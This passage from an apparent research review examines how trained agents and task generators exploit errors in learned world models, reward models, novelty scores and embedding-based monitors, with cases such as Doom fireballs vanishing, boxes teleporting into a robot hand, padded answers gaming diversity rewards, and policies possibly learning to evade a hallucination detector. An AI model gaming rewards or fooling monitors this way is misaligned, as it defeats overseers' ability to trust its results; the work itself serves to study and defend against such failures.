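An agent can also steer a world into states where a monitor misses errors, even if the generator never changes. If the generator wrote the world as code, the agent may find a bug, but its actions don't rewrite the program. In a learned world, a network generates each frame from recent frames and the agent's latest actions, so the actions are inputs to the generator. If some actions make the network predict a success that wouldn't happen in reality, reinforcement learning makes the agent more likely to repeat them, just as it does with useful actions.

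### Monsters that stopped firing

The best-known early example is *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used a scene from the video game Doom where the player dodges fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. They trained another to predict the next frame's 64 numbers, and whether the player would die, from what had happened so far and the player's action. They then trained a small controller entirely inside these predictions, repeatedly adjusting it toward the versions that survived longest.

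In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that kept the monsters from firing at all in some games. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving. Neither trick exists in the real game. The controller received the prediction network's internal memory as input, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's internal state.

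They made such tricks harder to find by adding randomness. The prediction network gives a probability to each of several possible futures, and a setting called temperature, τ, controls how evenly the game samples from them. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If the network gives a new fireball a 10% chance, that chance falls to about one in 3.5 billion at τ = 0.1 and rises to 13% at τ = 1.15. The table gives average survival times for controllers trained at different temperatures.

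| Temperature | Learned game | Real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play lasted 210 steps in the real game, slightly longer than the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the learned game. At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters in the learned game never fired whatever the controller did, so it had nothing to learn, and the result isn't really a clever exploit. Higher temperatures made exploits harder to find, but at 1.30 the learned game became so difficult that the controller learned less.

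### Boxes that moved by themselves

Researchers now train robot policies inside video world models. The world model takes recent frames and a short sequence of planned movements, generates the next frames, and builds on them in the next step. A separate reward model evaluates whether the resulting video shows success. Wang, Deng and colleagues explain that these world models sample from visual patterns in their training data instead of calculating from physical laws, so objects can appear or vanish without cause.

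*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (Amigo, Khorrambakht et al., 2026) describes a humanoid robot policy that exploited errors in its world model while learning to grasp a box by its handle and lift it. In the world model, the policy learned to move the hand into a lifting pose, and the box teleported into its grasp. In another case, the hand stayed at a distance while an "invisible force" pulled the box toward it.

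Errors in the reward model can have a similar effect. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model judged a robot's attempts at an assembly task. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

Published rates of exploitation are hard to find. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tracked a policy's success rate both in a world model and in the conventional simulator that the model imitated. The rate in the world model could keep rising while the rate in the simulator lagged behind. This suggests exploitation, but it doesn't show what share of the successes in the world model were false.

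*Rollback* (2026) gives a more reassuring figure. It took the actions from eight failed attempts by a real robot and replayed each attempt five times in an updated world model. The reward model scored none of the 40 replays as a success. Even if the replays were independent, the true rate of false successes could be as high as 7%. The actions also came from recordings, and a policy trained inside the world model would have had more opportunity to find the model's errors.

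*World Models Dream of Success* (2026) proposes a more general check, which compares successful and failing actions from the same starting point. If V is the value a world model predicts, the check averages

V(successful actions) − V(failing actions)

over many pairs. A gap near zero means the predictions don't separate success from failure, even if they aren't especially optimistic. A policy training in such a world has little reason to prefer actions that work.

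### Fresh data, short rollouts and doubt

Amigo and colleagues ran the exploiting policies on the real robot and fine-tuned the world model on recordings of those runs. Over seven rounds, they added 4.4 hours of data to the original 16.5. In the examples they show, the updated model no longer produced the false movements, and their final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts. They compare the model's videos from before and after the updates, so it is unclear how much the updates raised the success rate.

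Jiang and colleagues measured the value of such data more directly. Policies trained inside a world model built from 1,500 recordings of the original policy averaged 75.8% success on two sets of tasks. Adding 1,000 more recordings of the original policy raised the average to 77.5%. Adding 1,000 recordings of the policy that had already trained in the world model instead raised it to 82.5%. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) describes a similar cycle, in which the improved policy collects new successes and failures for the world model.

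Shorter imagined attempts, or rollouts, also help because a world model accumulates errors as it builds on its own frames. Jiang and colleagues started some rollouts from real frames recorded near when the robot usually failed. Without this change, average success fell from 82.5% to 79.7%. *Dream to Remember* (2026) ends a rollout once a classifier is more than 90% confident that the robot has succeeded, so the policy can't keep collecting reward afterward. The researchers declined to optimize a policy inside another world model because they judged it too inaccurate.

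A third approach reduces the influence of uncertain predictions. *WIMLE* (2026) trains several world models and gives less weight to imagined steps where their predictions vary more. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replays every imagined success with new random noise and discards it if the reward model judges the replay a failure. This raised average success from 49.4% to 52.3% with one world model and from 54.5% to 57.1% with another. The largest gains came on long tasks.

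Replaying catches only inconsistent errors. If a set of actions produces a false success with probability q each time, the filter removes a fraction 1 − q of those false successes. It removes 80% when q is 0.2 and none when q is 1, so a policy trained on the surviving rollouts is still rewarded for exploiting the most consistent errors. Amigo and colleagues found such consistent errors in a smaller world model. The spread among its predictions was only 0.275 times their error, compared with 0.665 for the main model. Policies trained using only the smaller model failed every attempt on the real robots.

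Training in a flawed world can still be worthwhile. Jiang and colleagues raised average success across four sets of tasks from 40.5% to 69.5% with all their methods combined.

### Ordinary frames, false dynamics

A monitor that pools frame embeddings would miss a box jumping from a table to a hand, because the frames before and after the jump both look ordinary. A video encoder might register the jump, but the monsters that stopped firing would be harder to detect. The real game also has moments without fireballs, so a short clip of a quiet room looks normal. The fault is in how the room responds to the player's actions, and a monitor that reads only video doesn't receive those actions.

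In *HaWMPO*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to detect false predictions from a world model. People examined 50 short clips generated by the model and marked 18 as hallucinated. The researchers calculated how often each method gave a hallucinated clip a worse score than a sound one, where guessing would achieve 50%. A measure of image quality achieved 31%, so the false clips tended to look slightly better. Comparing DINOv3 embeddings of the predicted frames with embeddings of the real frames that followed achieved 91%. The embeddings therefore contained useful information, but using it required a real recording of the same actions, which a monitor that checks whether a clip looks typical does not have.

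Measures of whole collections can also be misleading. Jiang and colleagues tested OpenSora, a video generator adapted into a world model, on sequences of 128 and 512 frames. Its average perceptual error against the true frames rose from 0.069 on the shorter sequences to 0.105 on the longer ones, but its FVD, the video version of the Fréchet distance, improved from 111.6 to 89.4. FVD scores for different lengths aren't strictly comparable, but a developer who relied on them could have concluded that the longer rollouts were safer.

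FVD did give a useful warning in the experiments by Wang, Yu and colleagues. For one set of tasks, which contained objects new to the world model, FVD was 233, compared with 92 or less for the other three sets. Training in that world raised success by only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 8.0 to 15.6 for the other sets. The failure was gross and appeared on recorded actions, before any policy had trained in that world.

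### What 500 random trajectories would show

Subtler faults may appear only after training, because a trained agent visits different states. Suppose a fault affects 1 in 1,000 trajectories, or complete attempts, when an agent acts at random, but 1 in 2 once the agent has trained. A developer checks 500 random trajectories with a monitor that recognizes the fault whenever it occurs. The expected number of faulty trajectories is 0.5, and the chance of finding none is

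0.999^500 ≈ 0.61

The developer would therefore see a clean sample 61% of the time. If 500 random trajectories contain no faults, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 0.6%. That conclusion is correct for random behavior, but the trained agent's rate is 50%. Five of the agent's trajectories would have a 97% chance of including at least one fault. The developer would need about 3,000 random trajectories to have a 95% chance of finding one.

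Which trajectories are sampled affects detection more here than the quality of the monitor. A monitor that recognized only a tenth of the faulty trajectories would still catch about 25 among 500 from the trained agent, while a perfect monitor would catch an average of 0.5 among 500 random trajectories.

It doesn't take much optimization to increase the rate this far. If 1 in 1,000 random trajectories is faulty and a faulty one always earns the highest reward, choosing the best of 693 finds a fault about half the time, since 0.999^693 is about 0.5. Amigo and colleagues trained their humanoid policy on 4 million imagined steps, equivalent to 62,500 episodes of 64 steps. At that rate, even an agent that never improved would encounter such a fault about 62 times.

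A monitor calibrated on random play might raise an alarm when a trained agent reaches unfamiliar states, whether through skill or an exploit, so the developer would have to recalibrate it. Recalibrating on the trained agent's imagined trajectories would make the monitor treat the exploit as normal. The developer needs recordings of that agent in the real environment, which would also directly reveal the fault the agent exploits.

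In *Trusting Imagined Futures*, Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an auditor on paired recordings of this kind, using imagined videos and real executions of the same actions. They trained it to identify cases where the predicted score was high but the real result was poor. Using the auditor to reject doubtful training examples raised a robot policy's success rate by 1.47 percentage points. The policy learned from a fixed set of recorded attempts, so it could not search for the auditor's errors.

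### Exploiting a world and evading a monitor

These experiments show that agents exploit errors in learned worlds and reward models, but not that agents change a world's content in response to a monitor. The Doom controller's reward depended only on survival, and the humanoid's depended on a reward model's score for the task. If their exploits also escaped a monitor, that would be a side effect of optimizing those rewards, because a passive alarm gives an agent no signal to learn from.

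Chen, Liu and colleagues came closest to creating such a signal. They trained a detector on DINOv3 features and the robot's actions, and used its hallucination score H, which runs from 0 to 1, to reduce the policy's reward R:

new reward = (1 − αH)R

With α = 0.3, a false success keeps at least 70% of its reward, so it still earns more than a failure. The policy can earn more either by avoiding false predictions or by finding ones that the detector misses. Compared with training without the detector, this reward raised success by 8.0 percentage points on one set of tasks and 2.6 on another, and lowered it by 2.4 on a third. The gains suggest that the policy did not mainly learn to fool the detector. However, the researchers tested the detector on a separate set of clips, so to find out whether the policy had learned to evade it, they would have to compare the detector's scores with human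 judgments on the trained policy's own rollouts.

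## How generators satisfy novelty and diversity scores without producing new tasks

A generator rewarded only for keeping an agent at a 50% success rate could write the same kind of task forever, using larger numbers as the agent improves. Open-ended generation systems try to prevent this by comparing each candidate task with an archive of past tasks and admitting or rewarding it if it is new. The comparison usually relies on embeddings or shared words, but two tasks that teach an agent the same thing can have very different embeddings and few words in common.

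### Tasks an agent can learn but doesn't need

Many systems choose tasks by learning progress, the recent change in an agent's success rate. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) point out in *OMNI* that an agent can make steady progress on endless minor variations, such as arranging silverware in slightly different ways. They argue that formulas for novelty don't solve this, because many superficially different solutions can satisfy them. OMNI instead uses a language model to judge which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent can already do.

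OMNI tested task selection in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft, with 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring repeats, such as collecting several pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 extremely hard tasks. When GPT-3 judged a task boring, OMNI multiplied its selection weight by 0.001. If an agent made equal progress on all the interesting and boring tasks and none on the hard ones, 86% of training would go to boring tasks under selection by learning progress alone, compared with 0.6% under OMNI if GPT-3 labeled every task correctly. Agents trained with OMNI did better than agents whose tasks were chosen by learning progress alone or at random.

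OMNI chose tasks from a fixed list in Crafter. Its successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), writes new tasks as code for a physics simulator. It picks a past task at random, retrieves the tasks with the most similar embeddings, and prompts a language model to propose a new one that builds on them. The retrieved tasks discourage the model from repeating a neighboring task, and they include failed tasks so that it avoids proposing others that are too hard.

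After generating the code for a new task, OMNI-EPIC retrieves the closest archived tasks, and a language model compares the new task with them to decide whether it is interesting. This second retrieval can catch a repeat of a task that was missing from the first model's prompt. The language model can also reject trivial variations that are far enough apart to pass a distance threshold, such as kicking a ball into a goal from a slightly different position.

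The embedding still determines which tasks the judge compares. If a new task repeats an old one but its embedding is closer to those of many other tasks, the old one may never reach the judge, and a better judge would not fix this.

Faldor and colleagues found that removing either the archive or the interest judgments made the tasks less varied. They measured variety by embedding the tasks, reducing the embeddings to two dimensions and counting the grid cells they filled. They measured progress by asking a language model whether each new task was interesting. Both measures resemble the tools that chose the tasks, so they could share those tools' errors. But they didn't train the task writer on these scores, so the only optimization pressure came from selection, as with Agent World Model's similarity filter.

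### Worlds that keep changing in CLIP space

Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, made novelty in an embedding the objective itself. Their method, ASAL, searches for simulations in which simple rules produce lifelike patterns. If f is CLIP and x_T is the frame at time T, ASAL looks for the rules that minimize

the average over T of [max f(x_T)·f(x_T′) over all earlier times T′]

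Each frame's score therefore depends on the earlier frame it most resembles. A simulation that alternates between two pictures gets the worst possible similarity, 1, once both have appeared. If every new frame has a similarity of 0.9 to its closest earlier frame, the average similarity is 0.9 and the novelty is 0.1.

Kumar and colleagues scored all 262,144 "life-like" cellular automata, grids in which each cell lives or dies depending on its current state and its number of living neighbors. Conway's Game of Life, the best-known example, ranked in the top 5%. This is encouraging because the search used no information about which automata people find interesting, but as many as about 13,000 others could rank above it. When the researchers repeated the search with raw pixels in place of CLIP, it found an automaton that soon stopped changing much, while the one found with CLIP kept changing.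 However, they plotted both automata's paths in CLIP's embedding space, which favors the one chosen with CLIP.

Eighteen yes-or-no choices define a life-like automaton, so a search has few ways to exploit CLIP. Neural cellular automata are much more flexible, and modern world generators are more flexible still. The researchers left neural cellular automata out of this search because they suspected that these automata might not produce meaningful structure.

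In a follow-up, *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models*, Baid, Erlebach and colleagues (2025) had a second model, Gemma-3, watch each simulation and propose a target for the next. CLIP then guided the search for a simulation that matched it. They ran eight rounds from each of nine starting prompts and compared the novelty of the last simulation with that of the first. When each simulation had to match only the newest target, novelty rose by 0.009 ± 0.004, from a typical level of about 0.05. When it had to match the whole list of targets, novelty changed by 0.002 ± 0.004, indistinguishable from zero.

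These scores measure novelty within one simulation, and the simulations looked quite different from one round to the next when only the newest target counted. With the full list of targets, Gemma-3 sometimes got stuck. In a run that started from "a flower", it repeated the target "fragment" in the last four rounds, and some patterns disappeared permanently.

### Random noise always looks new

Random noise has long been a problem for novelty scores. If each of the 150,528 values in an image is a random number between 0 and 1, the distance between any two such images is about 158, with little variation. The thousandth image is about as far from its nearest predecessor as the second was from the first, so a generator rewarded for pixel differences could keep scoring well by producing only static.

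Zhang and colleagues note that methods that choose tasks by regret may also favor random tasks over learnable ones. If a coin toss decides whether the agent scores 1 or 0, the best return is 1 and the average is 0.5, so the estimated regret stays at 0.5 however long the agent trains. Learning progress handles this case better because the success rate never changes. It would also assign almost no value to the random checker that earned the full reward under GenEnv's formula.

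A pretrained encoder offers some protection against noise, because it discards much of the detail that distinguishes one sample of noise from another. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let language models talk to one another without a topic and embedded the text from every ten rounds. Raising the temperature of one model, Phi-4, from 0 to 2 made its word choices much more random and increased its vocabulary about 36-fold, but the average embedding distance between separate conversations fell from 0.45 to 0.02.

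This protection failed when the researchers trained a model to increase embedding distance. They rewarded each of Qwen-7B's messages with

0.7 log(1 − s_recent) + 0.3 log(1 − s_early)

where s_recent measures similarity to recent messages and s_early measures similarity to the start of the conversation. (A tiny constant keeps the logarithms finite.) They tested 13 kinds of intervention, and this was the only one that significantly increased the distance between conversations. But the model had begun to write repetitive nonsense. One run produced endless variants of "next step" in several languages, while another repeated fragments about doing things "mathematically". The conversations were far apart because each had settled on different nonsense.

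The failure was visible in a much simpler measure, the number of distinct words, which stopped growing early in training. In the temperature experiment, counting words would have been misleading and the embeddings were more informative. The reinforcement learning experiment shows that an encoder can treat ordinary noise as repetitive and still give a high score to nonsense that a model has learned to produce by training against that score. It consisted of only three runs of one small model, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

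### Clusters and padding

A generator can satisfy a diversity score with sensible content. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, trained models to give varied answers to the same prompt. Asked 100 times to recommend a city, a model trained without a diversity reward chose Tokyo 97 times. A model rewarded for the average distance between its answers' embeddings chose New Orleans or Asheville 85 times.

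Average pairwise distance can favor a few widely separated clusters over a more varied set of answers. Suppose distance is one minus cosine similarity. If two answers have embeddings that point one way and two have embeddings that point the opposite way, the average distance over all six pairs is 1.33. Four answers with embeddings at right angles to one another average only 1, although all four are different.

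Chen and colleagues propose rewarding the determinant of the similarity matrix, which measures the squared volume the embeddings span. The determinant is 0 for the two opposite clusters and 1 for the four perpendicular answers. With a version of this reward, the model named 11 cities, though Budapest still accounted for 45 of the 100 answers.

The better statistic didn't stop the model from padding its answers. The researchers first combined the diversity reward with a reward for a correct final answer on grade-school mathematics problems. The model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant material, such as a different problem, to make its responses more varied. When the researchers multiplied the diversity reward by each response's similarity to the question, the model added material that resembled the question. For example, after working out the length of Bobby's breaks at the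 office, it invented a problem about walking Bobby's dog.

The padding stopped when a reward model graded the whole response. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) instead caps the diversity reward and gives it only for correct solutions. The padded answers were also correct, so only the cap would have helped against them. A world generator could similarly add elaborate rooms that the agent never has to enter.

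### A falling penalty and rising repetition

The most direct evidence about task generators comes from Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*. They studied R-Zero, a self-play system in which a model called the Challenger writes mathematics questions and another called the Solver answers them. The Solver attempts each question several times, and s is the share of attempts that give the most common answer. The Challenger's reward for a question is

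min(s, 1 − s) − λ|C|/|B|

where B is the current batch of questions, C is the group of similar questions to which this one belongs, and λ is the weight of the penalty. The first term is highest when half the attempts agree. The second is a repetition penalty. With λ = 1 and a batch of 100, a question in a group of 20 loses 0.20, while a question unlike any other loses 0.01. R-Zero forms the groups with BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences that researchers developed to evaluate translations.

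Li and colleagues compared how the questions would be solved and found that repetition rose during training, both within rounds and across them, even though the falling penalty suggested that the questions were becoming more varied. They also gave GPT-4o each new question with its three nearest predecessors, and the share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84%.

Those percentages are high partly because the instructions told GPT-4o to lean toward "duplicate" and to apply that label to any two questions that used the same technique. Some of the increase may come from the archive's growth, which gives each new question more predecessors to match, but that can't explain the rising repetition within rounds.

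R-Zero's penalty has two weaknesses. It compares questions only within a batch, so the Challenger can reuse last round's questions at no cost. It also measures wording. Consider a puzzle about chickens and rabbits with 35 heads and 94 legs, and another about motorcycles and cars with 35 vehicles and 94 wheels. Both reduce to

x + y = 35 and 2x + 4y = 94

but they share few phrases. If a batch contained 100 such puzzles in sufficiently different words, each would lose only 0.01, as if they were all new.

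### Comparing solutions instead of wording

R-Diverse gives the Challenger a lasting memory and compares questions by the programs that would solve them. A coding model translates each question into a short Python program, replacing names such as "rabbits" with neutral variables, and an encoder embeds the program. The two puzzles above should produce nearly identical programs, and therefore similar embeddings.

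R-Diverse uses these embeddings for the penalty within each batch and for a new penalty on resemblance to earlier rounds:

0.5 × max(0, m − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, a − 0.25)

Here m is the question's highest cosine similarity to any stored question, and a is its average similarity to all of them. For example, a question with m = 0.9 and a = 0.35 loses 0.25. The m term penalizes near-copies, and the a term penalizes questions in areas the Challenger has already covered heavily. Old questions also make up 30% of the Solver's training data, so that it retains earlier skills.

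Starting from a 4-billion-parameter model, R-Diverse averaged 52.59 on seven mathematics benchmarks after five rounds of training, compared with 49.07 for R-Zero after three. R-Zero got worse with more training, falling to 42.9 by the fifth round, almost back to the original model's 42.58. R-Diverse improved in every round and was already ahead after three, at 50.68. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the gap was smaller, 56.46 to 54.69.

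Li and colleagues also removed parts of the method from the 4-billion-parameter version.

| Version of R-Diverse | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 52.59 |
| No memory of earlier rounds | 49.62 |
| No comparison of solutions | 50.50 |
| No translation into code | 50.79 |
| Code, but no embeddings | 51.05 |

Removing the memory hurt performance the most, so much of the benefit came from comparing questions against a longer history. The smaller differences are hard to interpret because the score on one benchmark, AIME25, rose from 2.19 in the second round to 16.04 in the fourth, which is enough by itself to move the average by 2 points.

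R-Diverse replaced a failed word-overlap penalty with one based on embeddings. It therefore shows that a generator can game a surface measure of diversity, but not that embeddings fail under the same pressure. Its results are modest evidence in favor of embeddings that represent how a task is solved. *Learning What to Practice* (2026), which appeared seven months after R-Diverse, still uses R-Zero's word-overlap penalty within each batch.

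### Would the new measure last?

The Challenger in R-Diverse trained for only 25 steps, five per round, so it had little opportunity to find errors in the new measure. An image generator discussed earlier trained for 50,000 steps before its Inception and CLIP scores began to move in opposite directions, though the two kinds of training aren't directly comparable.

Most of the diversity scores that Li and colleagues report wouldn't reveal such errors, because they use the same code embeddings that the Challenger trained on. GPT-4o's judgments are only partly independent of those embeddings, which were also used to select the three earlier questions that GPT-4o compared with each new one. The share of duplicates it found in R-Diverse fell from 59% to 53%, but worse retrieval could also produce a fall. Suppose the true share of duplicates stays at 60%, while the retrieval includes the matching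 question 90% of the time at first but only 50% later. A perfect judge would then report a fall from 54% to 30%.

The mathematics scores are better evidence because they don't depend on the embeddings. The same is true of the original model's results on the new questions, which were graded against GPT-4o's answers. The model solved 47.5% of a sample from the first round and 39.0% of a sample from the fifth, so the questions became harder, but that could have happened without them requiring new skills.

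The Challenger could game the new measure by padding the solution. For example, it could ask for the number of rabbits multiplied by the number of primes below 20. The program would need an extra loop, which might move its embedding a long way, but the Solver would mostly practice the same pair of equations. A behavioral measure such as Enhanced POET's might be harder to game this way if the extra step didn't change how different agents ranked on the question.

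The measure also does not test whether a question has an answer. In one of the first-round examples that Li and colleagues print, the task is to find the smallest positive integer n such that n² has twice as many divisors as n. No such number exists, because a square always has an odd number of divisors and twice any whole number is even. A question like this could count as new and also receive a high reward for difficulty if the Solver's guesses split in the right proportions.

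A longer experiment could test whether the measure stays reliable. *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems* (2026) compared R-Zero with its own method over four rounds, changing only the question writer's reward and starting point. Researchers could use a similar design to run R-Diverse for 50 rounds, with 5, 50 or 500 Challenger steps per round. In each round, people could label the techniques needed for a random sample of 200 questions without using the code embeddings. If the embeddings kept spreading out while the number of techniques stopped growing, the Challenger would probably be exploiting the measure.

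The researchers could then train fresh copies of the Solver on equal numbers of questions from each version of the Challenger and test them on problems from outside the system. If the most heavily trained Challenger's questions scored highest on diversity but improved the Solver less than the other versions' questions did, the new measure would have failed in the same way as word overlap.

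## Whether robust encoders and held-out monitors close the gaps

A developer who expects a generator to game an encoder can try to make the encoder harder to mislead, or keep a second encoder out of the generator's training. Researchers have made clear progress against faint pixel changes and misleading words, but much less against differences that encoders fail to register. A held-out encoder loses some of its independence each time a developer acts on its score.

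### Training CLIP to ignore faint changes

The usual defense against faint pixel changes is adversarial fine-tuning. At each step, researchers search for the small change to an image that most misleads the encoder, then adjust the encoder to resist it. TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022, alters labeled ImageNet photographs to make CLIP choose the wrong label, then trains the image encoder so that CLIP chooses the right one. This makes CLIP more robust but distorts its embeddings of things outside ImageNet's categories.

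Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced FARE, which needs no labels. Its loss for an image x is

L(x) = max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖² over images z that differ from x by at most ε in every pixel value

Here φ₀ is the original CLIP encoder, which stays frozen, and φ is the copy being trained. The loss depends on the altered image z whose embedding under φ is farthest from φ₀(x), the original embedding of the unaltered image x. Lowering the loss therefore pulls even the worst-case embedding toward φ₀(x). Because z can equal x, the loss also keeps the embeddings of ordinary images close to their original values. The fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation of CLIP's original training.

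Schlarmann and colleagues compared the encoders on 13 image datasets not used in the fine-tuning. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 4/255 lets each value change by up to four levels, which a person might notice only by looking closely. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Encoder | Unaltered images | Changes up to 2/255 | Changes up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
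| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

FARE kept more of CLIP's ordinary accuracy than TeCoA did, but the losses were uneven. FARE training at 4/255 reduced CLIP's accuracy on satellite photographs from 62.6% to 18.3%, but slightly improved it on photographs of common objects. A developer whose worlds don't look like ImageNet's photographs would have to measure the loss of accuracy on those worlds.

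### Newer defenses and stronger attacks

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier methods lose accuracy because they train on a narrow set of labeled images. Its method, AdvFLYP, trains the encoder to match altered versions of a million web images with their captions, much as CLIP was originally trained. It also penalizes embeddings that move far from those of the unaltered images. With changes of up to 1/255, accuracy across 14 datasets rose from 0.05% to 37.74%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 62.03% to 55.84%. FARE, retrained for the same comparison, scored 59.45% on unaltered images but only 20.97% under attack.

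AdvFLYP's protection weakened quickly as the permitted change grew, with accuracy falling from 20.35% at 2/255 to 3.98% at 4/255. These results used a smaller version of CLIP than the one in the table and training at only 1/255, so they don't show that AdvFLYP is worse than FARE at larger changes.

Xing and colleagues also found that a defense can appear to work because the test is too weak. A rival method, TGA-ZSR, scored 37.93% against a common ten-step gradient attack but 0.07% against AutoAttack, which combines several stronger attacks. This is a reason for caution about the results in *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), which leaves CLIP's weights unchanged and adds a corrective change to each incoming image. Average accuracy under attack rose from 2.73% to 46.04%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell by less than two points, but the defense was tested against the same kind of ten-step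 attack.

Most of this work concerns images, but *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) extends the approach to CLIP's text encoder, which matters for monitors that embed descriptions of worlds.

All these image defenses assume a limit on how much each pixel may change, but a world generator has no such limit. It can repaint a wall or add a sign, which changes some pixels by far more than four levels. Accuracy at 4/255 is therefore weak evidence of how a defense would perform against a generator that can draw whatever raises its score.

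### Comparing images instead of labeling them

Classification accuracy is also an imperfect guide to how well an encoder will work in a monitor that measures distances between images. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues tested distances directly in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They used the NIGHTS dataset, in which people chose which of two images was more similar to a third. The images differ in attributes such as pose, viewpoint, color and the number of items.

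One ordinary version of CLIP matched human judgments 87.2% of the time. Fine-tuning with FARE raised this to 90.6%, and raised agreement under attack at 4/255 from zero to 74.3%. Every robust version of CLIP and DINO tested improved on its original in the same way. Robustness did not reduce ordinary performance on this task, perhaps because the training suppressed fine pixel patterns that have little to do with what people notice.

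Robust embeddings were also harder to match with meaningless content. A search for images that matched a photograph's embedding produced recognizable pictures only with the robust encoder, as did the earlier search with captions. A generator trained to match a robust encoder's typical embeddings would probably have more trouble doing so with nonsense.

Croce and colleagues also built a filter for sexually explicit images, which works much like a simple embedding monitor. It gives each new image the label of the closest match among 1,500 labeled images. The attacker could use the encoder's gradients but did not know which labeled images the filter stored. With changes of up to 8/255, the share of explicit images that the filter caught fell from 91.6% to 4.2% with ordinary CLIP, but only from 92.2% to 75.0% with the robust version. Small changes remain a problem, since the filter still missed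 a quarter of the altered images with the robust version.

### Switching off the parts that carry text

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) reduced CLIP's response to written words in images without retraining the model. CLIP's image encoder divides a picture into patches, and components called attention heads move information from the patches into a summary vector, which becomes the embedding. If only a few heads carry information about written words into that vector, a developer can switch those heads off.

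To find where in the network the written words enter the summary vector, Hufe and colleagues trained linear probes on that vector after every layer, one to predict the object in the image and another to predict the word written over it. The object probe improved gradually through the network, while the word probe improved sharply in the second half. The researchers then added text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention to the picture fell on the text. In the smallest model, most heads did not attend disproportionately to the text, but a few in the later layers clearly did.

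The researchers tried switching off the heads one at a time, in descending order of how much they attended to text. They kept a head off if this improved accuracy on images with misleading words, and otherwise switched it back on. They stopped when accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row had brought no improvement. The procedure switched off 8 of 144 heads in the smallest model and at most 10.1% of the heads in any model.

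On images from 100 ImageNet categories with misleading words added, the method raised accuracy by 16.74 to 22.06 points, depending on the model. The model that gained most went from 46.70% to 68.76%, and its accuracy without the words fell by 0.66 points. No model lost a full point on ordinary ImageNet images, though one lost 1.74 points on photographs of aircraft. On photographs of real handwritten notes, the gains ranged from 9.44 to 31.11 points.

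The encoders became much worse at reading. Their accuracy at matching a picture of a word with the right word from a list fell by between 8.57 and 30.50 points, and the smallest model dropped from about 56% to 25% on the shorter lists. A monitor that uses an altered encoder may therefore make a different error, treating two rooms as the same when the sign on the only door says "push" in one and "pull" in the other. If an agent has to follow that sign, missing this difference is worse than detecting a false one because of a word on a wall.

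A developer could run both the ordinary and the altered encoder. If the ordinary embedding changed a lot and the altered one changed little, that would suggest written words were responsible, and text-recognition software could then extract them for a separate check. Hufe and colleagues found that detecting and blurring text beat their own method by 1.68 to 10.80 points on the images with added words. Blurring requires an extra pass over every image but leaves the encoder unchanged.

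The Dyslexify paper includes no tests against attacks designed to get around its defense. It describes such tests as infeasible because nobody can calculate a gradient for placing text. But the generator that learned to write the number of animals into its pictures needed only a score for each finished image, not a gradient. A similar generator could search for words, fonts or symbols that still move the altered encoder's embeddings.

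### Why robustness does little for blind spots

Dyslexify and adversarial fine-tuning reduce oversensitivity, but a faulty world often passes a monitor because of excessive invariance.

FARE's loss explains why it can't be expected to correct this error. Suppose fine-tuning moves the embedding of any ordinary image by a distance of at most r. If two images were a distance D apart under the original CLIP, then their distance under the new encoder lies between

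D − 2r and D + 2r

If FARE moves each embedding by at most r, two embeddings that were originally D apart end up between D − 2r and D + 2r apart (or between zero and D + 2r, if D is less than 2r). When the original embeddings coincide, the new ones can be at most 2r apart. The better FARE meets its objective, the smaller r becomes, and the more closely the new encoder reproduces CLIP's blind spots. Small differences can also disappear. The open and closed doors in the earlier example were 0.1 apart, so with r = 0.05 they could end up anywhere from 0 to 0.2 apart. A probe that detected the door under the original encoder would need testing again.

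Ordinary networks have extensive blind spots. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues found that they could change what almost any image showed without changing a network's hidden activations. A follow-up, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), reported that training networks to resist small input changes can make them miss changes in content more often.

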